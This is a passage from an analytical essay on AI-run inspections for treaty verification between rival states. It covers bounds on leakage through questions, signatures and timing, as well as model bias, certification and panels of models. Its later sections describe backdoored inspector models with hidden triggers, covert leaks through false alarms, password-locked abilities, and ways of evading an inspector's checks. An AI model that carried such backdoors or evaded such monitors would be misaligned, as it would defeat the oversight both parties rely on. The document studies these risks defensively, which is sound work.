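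A broader rule, such as a ban on "deceptive interference in another country's politics", would cover that trick and others that nobody has thought of yet. It would also be easier to negotiate, since each government can sign with its own meaning in mind. He et al. mention the same advantage for vague laws. But governments would then disagree about what the rule means at the first inspection, and the inspector model would decide which meaning applies.

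Some American judges already consult language models about the meaning of words. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters say that models are more consistent than a judge with a dictionary and closer to how most people would read a text. But He and colleagues found that models differ in how broadly they interpret rules when not told which interpretation to use, so the choice of model would partly decide what the treaty means. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked commercial models which party should win a court case and found that the same model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt.

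Two experiments suggest that AI models can apply legal rules more consistently than human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The human judges were swayed slightly by whether the defendant was sympathetic, whereas GPT-4o ignored this and followed precedent. In a separate experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case, AI models made no mistakes and human judges made several, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner sees this rigidity as a possible weakness in a judge. It is mostly a strength in an inspector for rival states, because neither side wants sympathy for the other to influence the findings. But a rigid inspector will also apply a badly drafted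 test exactly as written.

A regulator and a company can accept broad wording because a court can settle what it means. Rival states usually have no court that both would obey, so they should keep the test for a violation narrow. They can still use a broad question to choose which records the inspector reads more closely, since a wrong answer there wastes only computing time. They should also attach their agreed cases to the test, with the reasons for each answer. GPT-4o tends to follow precedent, which suggests that a model would follow these cases, and they would show it how to treat similar new ones.

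## Running an inspection and limiting what it reveals

Once the two sides have a violation test, they need a procedure for applying it. Rowstron's prototype, Agentic Witnessing, sets one out in detail.

### An inspection step by step

In Rowstron's example, a scientific journal wants to check whether a company's private code does what the company's paper describes. The company's program holds the files, the journal's program chooses the questions, and a third program, the inspector, runs between them in a trusted execution environment.

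1. The company signs a ticket that sets the terms of the session. It contains a random session number, the time, the company's public key, the maximum number of questions (40, for example) and the maximum number of requests the inspector may make to the company's program per question (50, for example).
2. The company starts the inspector, which generates a fresh pair of signing keys. The processor issues an attestation that covers the inspector's code, its new public key and the ticket. (Anyone who had extracted the processor's own key could forge this attestation.)
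3. The company computes a hash of every file and sends the inspector a signed list of the hashes as a commitment.
4. The journal's program asks a question.
5. The inspector looks for the answer by listing, searching and opening files. It recomputes the hash of each file it opens and stops the inspection if the result differs from the one on the list.
6. The inspector answers true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter outside the model blocks everything else.
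7. The company countersigns the answer, and the inspector issues a public certificate that the journal can check. The journal's program then picks its next question in light of the answers so far.
8. At the end, the inspector writes a private record of the questions, its reasoning and everything it read, and encrypts the record so that only the company can open it.

The company and the inspector also keep a running fingerprint of their exchange, known as a *hash chain*. The first value, *H*₀, is a hash of the file list and the ticket together. After the inspector's request *q*ᵢ and the company's reply *a*ᵢ, both sides compute

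*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Each value depends on the one before, so changing a reply would alter every later value. Both sides sign the chain as it grows, so the company can't later deny supplying a particular file. The signed record would also contain any text the company planted in a file to mislead the model.

Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal verification tools. One check showed that a company could not give the inspector two conflicting versions of the same file without leaving evidence in the chain. Such checks cover the messages between the programs and cannot show that the model's answers are right.

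Rival states would need to change some of these steps. Before issuing the certificate, the inspector sends each answer to the inspected party to countersign, so a state could refuse to sign an answer it disliked. The plan must specify what a refusal counts as.

The private record is a bigger problem, because Rowstron's system gives both sides a copy. The inspecting state would hold everything the inspector had read, protected only by encryption, and could read it later if it stole the key or broke the cipher. Giving that state only a hash of the record would be safer. In a dispute, the inspected state could still produce the record, and the hash would show whether that state had altered it.

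An inspection also gives the inspected party information about the inspecting state. The inspected party sees which files the inspector opens, and the private record lists every question. A state that asked about one customer because of a spy's report might expose the spy. The two states can avoid this by putting the same fixed questions to a random sample of records.

### The test on 21 code repositories

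Rowstron tried the system on 21 computer-science papers whose code is public, treating the code as if it were private. The inspecting party's program had to settle five questions about each repository:

- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production quality or only a good prototype?
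- Is all of its cryptography correct?

The program broke these into smaller questions that the inspector could answer with one word. There were 23 to 54 questions per repository, and the inspections took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent running the language model.

None of these inspections was secure. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so the prototype only emulated a trusted execution environment. The inspector also sent the material it read to a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on outside servers. Running a smaller model inside the protected processor would have kept the files private, but Rowstron considered such models much less capable.

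For the first two questions, the program answered "yes" 37 times out of 42. Rowstron checked the other five answers and thought they were right. One repository lacked the Linux kernel changes that its paper depended on, and another was little more than a skeleton. Rowstron then ran a control in which the inspecting party's program received the wrong paper, picked at random from the other 20. The program correctly answered "no" all 42 times.

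The control was fairly easy, since a random paper usually describes a completely different system, whereas a cheat would change something small. Better evidence comes from Rowstron's own project, where the inspector found that the code did not yet have the limit on the number of questions described in an early draft of the paper.

The other three questions concern only the code, so their answers should not depend on the paper. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share below 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. Rowstron also describes these questions as more subjective and the changed answers as borderline. But answers changed most often on the cryptography question (8 of 21), and whether cryptography is correct is largely a matter of fact.

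Other answers contradicted each other. The program concluded that the skeleton repository did not implement its paper, but also that the code was complete. It carries nothing over between the five questions, so it could not detect the conflict. In another case, it concluded that the code implemented the paper, then reported that searches for the paper's main algorithms had found nothing. That paper directs readers to a different branch of the repository, so the program had probably read the wrong version of the code.

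For comparison, Rowstron gave Google's coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the same papers and code. Its answers differed on 11 of the 105 items, all on the last three questions. The matching answers are weak evidence of accuracy, because both systems used the same model.

The two states should run each question many times on practice material and rewrite or drop any whose answers vary between runs. They could also have the inspector answer a question several times and release only the majority answer, which would reveal no more than a single answer does.

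### How much the answers can reveal

A dishonest inspecting party could use true-or-false questions to copy a secret. It might ask whether the first binary digit of an encryption key is 1, then whether the second is, and so on. The limit on questions in Rowstron's ticket is meant to prevent this.

One question with four possible answers has four outcomes, and two such questions have 4 × 4 = 16. In general, *K* questions with *A* possible answers each have *A*^*K* outcomes. A *bit* is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities, so the most that a session can reveal is

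log₂(*A*^*K*) = *K* × log₂ *A* bits

Forty questions with four possible answers each can reveal at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. This limit holds even if the model contains a backdoor or the questions are malicious, because the filter lets through only the four permitted words.

A typical encryption key has 256 bits, so after one session that revealed 80 bits, the inspecting party would still face 2^176 possible keys. But the limit applies to each session separately, so four sessions are enough to extract the whole key at two bits per question. Weekly sessions could reveal 52 × 80 = 4,160 bits a year, enough for 16 such keys. A cap on each session therefore does not protect a short secret that never changes.

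A single pass-or-fail verdict each week reveals at most 52 bits a year. That is much better, but some valuable secrets are very short.

| Secret | Size | Weekly session of 40 questions with four answers | Weekly pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a company uses a particular training method | 1 bit | First session | 1 week |
| The exact number of chips in a facility, up to a million | 20 bits | First session | 20 weeks |
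| A location on Earth, to the nearest square kilometre | 29 bits | First session | 29 weeks |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | Fourth session | Almost 5 years |

These are worst cases, in which someone has rigged the questions or the model to make every answer reveal as much of the secret as possible. Honest verdicts reveal far less. If everyone expects a state to pass 99% of the time, a verdict reveals only 0.08 bits on average, or about four bits a year.

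The two states may want verdicts besides pass and fail, such as missing record, unclear rule and software error. With five possible verdicts, each one can carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so a year of weekly audits can reveal about 121 bits. Whether that is too much depends on what else is in the records.

Limiting the inspector to one verdict for the whole sample matters much more. With a sample of 5 million workloads, a separate pass or fail for each one could release 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. Even the total number of violations could carry 22 bits, since it could be anything from zero to 5 million.

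The inspected party issues the tickets, so it can keep a running total across all sessions and stop issuing them at a lifetime limit. The total should include sessions with other inspecting parties, because they might share what they learn. The inspected party can also keep its keys out of the records that the inspector reads and replace them regularly, but it can't change a building's location.

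### Signing the questions in advance

Agentic Witnessing limits how many questions the inspecting party asks but lets it choose them, although Rowstron notes that the inspected party could easily be given a say over each one. *Auditor in a box* (2026), a blog post with a working prototype, describes a stricter arrangement in which an inspection plan sets out every step in advance. Some steps are short programs whose exact text the parties sign, and others are instructions to a named open-weight model. The last step can be a filter in ordinary code that releases only a single bit per run, whatever the model does.

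A related paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, applies signed plans to AI companies that monitor their customers' chats. A company that looks for people seeking help with biological weapons could use the same system to look for people with certain political views just by changing the description of what to flag, and customers would never know. Under the proposed protocol, the customer and the company agree on the scope of monitoring, the system never runs a query outside that scope, and both must sign again to change it.

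This could help with customers who want the company to keep none of their data. A company that deletes every chat can check only one message at a time, so it may miss a dangerous project that somebody has split into harmless-looking requests. *Auditor in a box* suggests that the company keep the chats but encrypt them with a key that only the protected processor can recover, so that the company can't read them. Since only the same software on the same chip can recover the key, a broken chip could make the whole archive unreadable.

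In the prototype's main example, a customer uploads a batch of chats, and the AI company may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The model sorts the chats, and ordinary code checks the result for personal details and releases only totals, with a minimum group size of three. In a batch of 100 chats, the number about work could be anything from 0 to 100, so the answer could reveal up to 6.7 bits rather than just one.

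The prototype runs in a real trusted execution environment, but it is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and no determined opponent has tried to break it.

If a plan allows any question within a certain scope, something has to decide whether each question is in scope. When both the scope and the question are in plain language, deciding is another task for a model, which can get it wrong. Rival states should therefore sign the exact questions.

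An inspector with fixed questions cannot follow up on a surprising answer. *Auditor in a box* proposes that an outside evaluator first look around an AI company and work out what is worth asking. The evaluator would turn those questions into automatic checks that release perhaps one bit a week, and would return periodically to add new checks and confirm that the old ones were still connected to the company's systems. As a partial precedent, the evaluation group METR has placed one of its staff inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. Rival states are less likely to welcome such a visitor, so they would have to negotiate every new question.

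### Letting the model answer in its own words

A bare verdict is of little use to an inspecting party that wants to know what went wrong. Duddu and He's trusted model environment lets the model reply in free text and uses two defences to try to keep secrets out of the reply. The first is *latent adversarial training*, in which an algorithm disturbs the model's internal activations to make it as likely as possible to leak a secret, and the model learns not to leak it even then. The second is a separate model that checks each reply for secrets and rewrites the reply if it finds any.

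Duddu and He ran three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on real secure hardware from Intel and Nvidia. The models answered questions about a private document, found categories common to several private sets, and answered questions from a private database. Queries designed to extract secrets succeeded 49–100% of the time without the defences, depending on the model and the task, and 0–4% of the time with both defences.

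The second defence, the checking model, was essential. Some queries asked a model to describe a secret or spell it out instead of repeating it. In one case, the special training raised the success rate of such queries from 61% to 89%, and the checking model then cut it to 5%.

The defences lowered the models' accuracy on general-knowledge and common-sense questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. The models did their assigned tasks almost as well as before, except that one model's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In the document task, the check increased the time per answer from 2 or 3 seconds to between 10 and 12, or to about 40 if the answer needed rewriting.

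These leakage rates are probably too low. Duddu and He counted only secrets that an automatic tool had marked in advance, such as names, places and dates, and they acknowledge that this makes the figures a lower bound. The tool would not mark an unusual engineering technique. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the replies and to judge whether a paraphrased secret had leaked, so it may have missed the same leaks in both roles.

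Even if each malicious query has only a 3% chance of extracting a secret, an opponent who makes 40 independent queries has a 70% chance of extracting at least one.

| | Agentic Witnessing | Auditor in a box | Trusted model environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the questions | The inspected party limits their number | Both sides sign a plan | The system has no fixed list |
| What comes out | One of four answers per question | Whatever the plan allows, which can be one bit per run | Free text |
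| Worst case | 80 bits per 40 questions | One bit per run under the strictest plan | No calculated limit |
| Hardware in the tests | Emulated | Real, but the demonstration is not secure | Real |

Free text may suit companies that want help with ordinary business data and can tolerate an occasional leak. A short list of fixed verdicts is much safer for the two rival states.

### Signals outside the answer

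The leakage formula counts only the words that pass through the filter. An inspector can also send information through its signature, its timing or its choice of when to fail.

During the Cold War, cryptographers discovered that digital signatures could carry hidden messages that nobody could detect. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a system the United States was considering in 1978, which would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The silos' messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. At first, the messages hidden in such signatures held only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred.

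ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes how the system would have worked. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" along with a cryptographic checksum, computed by a module that the Soviets had built. Simmons, who worked at Sandia, realised that a suitably designed module could hide the missile's location in the checksum. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The system was never used, reportedly because of its cost. (One reader of the blog doubted parts of the story, including which missile it concerned.)

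The certificates in Agentic Witnessing have the same weakness. The inspector's signatures are 512 bits long, so they could carry far more information than the 80 bits of answers. Software that follows the specification for this type of signature can produce only one signature for a given key and message, but nobody can tell from the signature alone whether the software followed it. The inspected party must rely on its own reading of the code and on the attestation that this code is running. If the inspecting state can post someone beside the machine, a display that shows only "pass" or "fail" would remove the need to send out a signature.

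The time an inspector takes to answer can reveal more than the answer itself. When Rowstron put simple questions to the inspector about the prototype's own code, the answers took between 16 and 126 seconds, partly because some needed more searching than others. A rigged inspector that could choose any of 20 different minutes in which to reply could send log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits through the delay, more than twice as much as through the answer. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours. Duddu and He built a version of this defence in which the model always generates the same number of tokens. The problem is much easier if the inspector gives a single weekly verdict, since the machine can finish early and wait until an agreed hour to report it.

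An inspector that kept records from one week to the next could also slowly release a secret it had read only once. Shumailov and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to guarantee that no data remains, so operators have to take steps such as switching them off and on again.

False alarms are harder to deal with because they look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose the inspecting state has planted a backdoor that makes the model report a violation whenever the records show that the rival state uses a certain training method. The rival appeals and proves that it broke no rule, and everyone blames the model's imperfect judgement, but the inspecting state has learned from the false alarm that its rival uses the method.

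Such a model could leak information with only a few false alarms. If it were limited to one a year, it could raise it in any of 52 weeks or not at all, which gives 53 possibilities, or 5.7 bits. An investigation of the alarm might reveal more if it gave the inspecting state access to records it would not otherwise have seen.

A fault can carry a signal in the same way. If a system meant to report only "pass" or "fail" sometimes crashes, it has a third outcome, which raises the limit from 52 bits a year to 82. It seems better for the states to treat a fault as a separate verdict and accept the extra 30 bits than to count every crash as a fail, because then a broken fan might lead to an accusation of cheating.

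An inspected state that expects to fail can also abuse faults by supplying a file that does not match its hash, which makes the inspector stop with an error. The plan should require a rerun on the same records and treat repeated failure to supply them as a violation. Each rerun and each appeal that the inspector decides produces another verdict, so the inspected state must count them all toward its lifetime limit.

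## Choosing a model that rival parties will accept

An output filter limits what a rigged model can leak, but it can't stop the model from giving a wrong verdict. The inspecting state worries that the model will miss violations, and the inspected state worries that it will report false ones. They have five main ways to find a model that both will accept.

| Source of the model | What the parties must trust | Main weakness |
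|---|---|---|
| One side | The rival that built it | The builder can make it lenient or hostile |
| A neutral supplier | The supplier's honesty and security | Either state may have bribed or hacked the supplier |
| A published open-weight model | Their own ability to examine it | Anyone can practise against a copy |
| Joint training under observation | The training records and the computers | High cost, and data that nobody can fully check |
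| A panel of models | That most members are sound and fail separately | Models often fail together |

The inspecting party needs to trust the model more than the inspected party does, because it relies on the model to catch violations. The filter and the right to appeal give the inspected party some protection even from a hostile model. A regulator could therefore run its own model on a company's records, as long as the company can contest the result. This arrangement is riskier between rival states, because a false accusation may damage a treaty before anyone hears the appeal.

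Neutral suppliers are hard to find. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested models from France, Germany, Canada and South Korea alongside American and Chinese ones. But all four countries are American allies, so China may not regard their companies as neutral.

### Openness against secrecy

Secure hardware gives the parties a reason to choose an open model, because an attestation is of little use to someone who can't examine the software it identifies, including the model. But Shumailov and colleagues also warn that an adversary with a copy of an open model can search in private for inputs that produce wrong answers. A contractor running an influence campaign could reword its requests until the copy returned "no violation". With a secret model, the contractor's only feedback would be one verdict a week covering millions of workloads.

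Keeping the model secret is worse than making it public if only one side has it. A state that supplied the inspector could keep a copy and practice evading it while its rival could not, and no one can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file.

The states could instead examine a secret model together, without either keeping a copy, in a neutral data centre that both oversee. Harack and colleagues propose that nothing should enter or leave such a centre unless both sides agree. Experts from each state could spend weeks there testing a neutral supplier's model, although the states would still have to trust the supplier with its own copy.

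Published models also differ in how much of them an examiner can see. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 are open source in this sense. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia releases much but not all of the data. An examiner who has the weights can try any input and study the model's internal activity, and one who also has the training data can search it for what somebody taught the model.

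### Where the best open models come from

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on this index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

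Estimates of the gap differ. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and judged it about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

A lag of a few months probably does not rule out using an open model as the inspector. Ergo roughly matches the best public model of early June 2026, and an inspector only has to apply a written test accurately. The lag matters more if the inspected state uses a stronger closed model to disguise its violations. That state may also have better models than the public ones, since Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score in private first.

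Nationality is the bigger obstacle for the United States and China. If they pick the most capable open model, the United States must rely on a Chinese product to catch Chinese violations and to judge American records fairly. If they pick Ergo, China must rely on an American one in the same way, and the inspector is about three months less advanced. That lag is small, so the states should choose a model by how well it does the inspection task and how evenly it treats them, not by its general ranking.

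Size is another reason not to pick the top model automatically. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, making it more than 300 times the size of the models that Duddu and He ran on secure hardware. At one byte per parameter, its parameters alone would fill the memory of nearly 40 Nvidia H100 chips, and the states would have to secure all of them.

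### National bias

A model might be more lenient toward its maker's country. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that models do treat countries differently, but they don't always favor the country of their maker.

Some of the tests come from the US government, one of the two rivals, and can detect bias towards China but not towards the United States. In late 2025, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

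In tests for the company Vals AI, Ozerov asked newer models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The Chinese models sometimes criticised their government. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, and often endorsed official positions instead. This is a problem for inspections because slanted judgements are harder to spot than refusals.

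Most of the models, American ones included, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. An inspector auditing both states would read mostly Chinese records in one data centre and mostly English ones in the other. It could therefore treat the two countries unequally because of the language of their records.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, tested for bias in either direction. Four models gave scores from 0 to 100 to the same two policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the name of the foreign supporter changed. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment and asked for a short justification with each score.

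| Model | US support, score only | Chinese support, score only | US support, with reasons | Chinese support, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

If the pass mark were 70, GPT-5 would on average pass a policy supported by the United States and fail the same policy supported by China when it didn't have to give reasons. Claude Sonnet's penalty for Chinese support was 8 points for the customs platform but about 27 for the cyber system, which is closer to what a treaty inspector would read. DeepSeek showed almost no difference between the two countries until it had to give reasons, and then it scored policies supported by China 13 points lower. The sample was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and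 supporter.

DeepSeek also stood out in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), which collected 192,000 ratings of how far four models agreed with statements. Agreement fell in all four when the prompt attributed the statement to a person from China. It fell most in DeepSeek, by about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the prompt attributed the text to "a person" and at 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position, so a low score for a Chinese author did not mean that DeepSeek sided with China's rivals.

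*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) looked for the origin of such biases. For each of seven small open-weight models, Bladon and Bent compared the *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, with the version after *post-training*, in which the maker trains the model further to answer users. The models read short stories about two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. To separate real preferences from habits such as choosing the first answer, Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and also asked which had acted less justifiably.

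Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Post-training moved six of the seven models towards their maker's country or bloc. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference, but the post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. However, it was the only one of the four Chinese models to end up clearly pro-China. With only seven models, the match between the makers' locations and the direction of the shifts could be partly luck. The base models may also have had preferences that the questions did not reveal.

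None of these experiments involved a model applying a treaty rule to a record, and a narrow violation test should leave less room for opinion. Bias would probably do the most harm in borderline cases, like that of the exiles who post under false names.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions to be fair did little to change which country's version of history a model preferred. Retraining has had mixed results. Developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a model derived from a DeepSeek model acknowledged evidence of Uyghur detention camps that the original had denied.

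Software could also replace country names with "State A" and "State B" before the model reads a record. This is easy and worth doing, though the record's language and subject will often reveal the country.

### What verified training can show

If post-training causes much of the bias, the states could start from a published base model and do the post-training together, using cases they have both approved. This would cost far less than training a model from scratch. They would still need evidence that the finished model came from the agreed process and that nobody swapped it for another.

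Harack and colleagues set out the records this requires. The states first agree on a *training plan*, which lists the data, algorithms, settings and starting parameters. If they start from a published model, they can check its hash. If they train from scratch, the starting parameters are random numbers that neither state should be able to choose. To prevent this, each state could commit to a secret number, and the computer could combine the two after both states reveal them.

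During training, the computers save a *training transcript*, which includes snapshots of the changing parameters. A checker can then take one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training, and see whether the result matches the following snapshot. Evidence that a transcript produced a particular model is called a *proof of training*. Because chips differ slightly, the results may not match exactly, so the states must agree on a tolerance. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. Repeating a random tenth of it takes less, but the checker would miss tampering confined to a single stretch nine times out of ten.

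A proof of training is strong evidence that the declared data and method produced the model, but it does not show that the data were harmless. One state might propose training examples written by its own model, which could pass on that model's habits, a process known as *distillation*. Harack and colleagues think distillation would be very hard to detect, because the algorithm and the amount of computing can look completely ordinary. They consider it probably infeasible to trace every example to its source, since this would mean tracking everything that all large models produce.

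The proof also does not show everything the model can do. Harack and colleagues describe a model with some abilities that stay hidden until it receives a password, and they are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would detect this. The states would therefore still have to look for backdoors in a model they had trained together.

They also can't create a proof of training once training is over. For a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would need to have kept a suitable training transcript and be willing to show it to the inspectors.

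### Certifying a model

Whatever its source, the model should pass a test that both states designed. Certification could follow five steps.

1. **Agree on the targets.** The states might require the model to miss fewer than 1% of violations and wrongly flag fewer than one compliant record in 100,000. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The states would therefore need about 300 violations and 300,000 compliant records, and more if they allow the model a few mistakes. People don't have to read all 300,000, because only a flagged record can be a false alarm.

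2. **Collect secret test cases from both sides.** Each state commits to its cases and the correct answers before the test. The model takes the test in a sealed facility, and its supplier receives only the totals. A state might submit wrong answers to sink a model it dislikes, so a joint committee should open and review the cases that the model failed. It should then retire them.

3. **Test for national bias.** Each state takes realistic records and makes copies in which the countries have changed places, in both languages. The verdict should stay the same. If it stays the same for all of 3,000 pairs, the states can be 95% confident that swapping the countries changes fewer than one verdict in 1,000.

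4. **Fix the exact version.** The certificate lists the hash of the parameters together with the prompt, software and settings, since a change to any of them could change the verdicts.

5. **Set an expiry date.** After six months, for example, the model must pass again on new cases or give way to a successor.

Some evidence suggests that secrecy makes a test harder to game. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 8 to 10 months on tests with private data but only 4 to 6 months on public tests. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, although the private tests may measure different skills.

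The test's format can also affect a model's results. When Ozerov forced models to answer only yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models reasoned much more about which answer the tester expected. DeepSeek's scores in Chupilkin's experiment also changed when it had to explain them. The states should test the model with the exact prompt and output format it will use during inspections, including any private reasoning before the verdict, and make the test cases look like ordinary records.

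Governments already do some of this work together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. A former US diplomat writes in Just Security that such joint work can produce results in days, and that ten governments already share evaluation methods. The diplomat recalls that CAISI once tested a DeepSeek model within a week, but the results went unpublished for months while officials hesitated. A treaty should set a deadline for publishing test results, so that neither government can block a certificate by delaying them.

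### Panels of models

Instead of agreeing on one model, the states could run several and go by the majority. Suppose there is a 10% chance, separately for each of five models, that someone has compromised it. An attacker needs three votes to control the verdict, and the chance of having at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose three or four models out of five. The panel looks more than ten times as safe as a single model.

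Requiring all five models to agree before reporting a violation would make false accusations very rare, but a single compromised model could then block any report. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Requiring only a majority balances the risks of false accusations and missed violations better.

The 0.9% figure holds only if the models' weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose that all five learned from the same dataset, or from the outputs of the same older model, and that there is a 5% chance that someone has planted something there that compromises them all. To keep each model's total risk at 10%, the separate risk must be about 5.3%. The panel's risk is then

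0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051

which is six times as high. If the whole risk came from the shared source, the panel would be no safer than one model.

Different models also often make the same honest mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although the best single model scored 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in 568 forecasts, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

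Buying from different companies does not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. Choosing models from both countries may help less than it seems, since in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), ten Chinese and ten American models all answered two surveys of values more like Americans than like Chinese people.

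During certification, the states can measure how often the models make the same mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of the violations and their mistakes are unrelated, both should miss about 1% of them. If both miss the same 8%, the second model adds little. Several weak models can also outvote a good one, so every model on the panel should meet the full error targets alone. The panel should release only the majority verdict, since five separate votes could reveal up to five bits of information.

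Who supplies the models also matters. A panel with two models from each state and one from a neutral country gives the states equal representation, but a state that has rigged both of its own models needs only one more vote for a majority. If each of the other three models has an independent 10% chance of being compromised by that state, it gets that vote 27% of the time. With one model from each state and three from separate neutral suppliers, it would need two more votes out of four, and its chance would fall to about 5%.

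## Checking the model for hidden backdoors

A model can pass every certification test and still contain a backdoor. A test shows how the model treats records like those in the test, but whoever planted the backdoor chose which records set it off. Suppose the inspected state has secretly arranged for the model to answer "no violation" whenever a record contains a certain sequence of six words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^24 possible sequences, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 32 million years to get through them. The 300,000 or so records in the certification test will almost certainly not include the right one. The state, however, can type it into any request it wants to hide. (A backdoor that makes the model accuse a rival falsely is harder to use, because the trigger has to appear in the rival's own records.)

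Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, examining the parameters, or weights, can't reveal tampering.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first precise definition of a hidden backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to work out how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model reverses its decision.

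The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the supplier's model from an honestly trained one. Let *D* be any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model honest. The definition requires that

|Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The *black-box* version of the definition covers examiners who can only submit inputs and see the answers, while the *white-box* version covers those who have the complete model, including its weights.

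Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved three main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. An inspector that answers pass or fail is acting as a classifier.

1. **Black-box, any classifier.** If secure digital signatures exist, every classifier has a backdoored version that no efficient examiner can distinguish from it by asking questions. The examiner can't find even one input on which the two versions differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones.
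2. **White-box, random Fourier features.** This older method passes data through a layer of random numbers and trains only what comes after it. Backdoors in such models can be undetectable even to an examiner who has the weights and the training data, provided that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Its hardness rests on that of well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.
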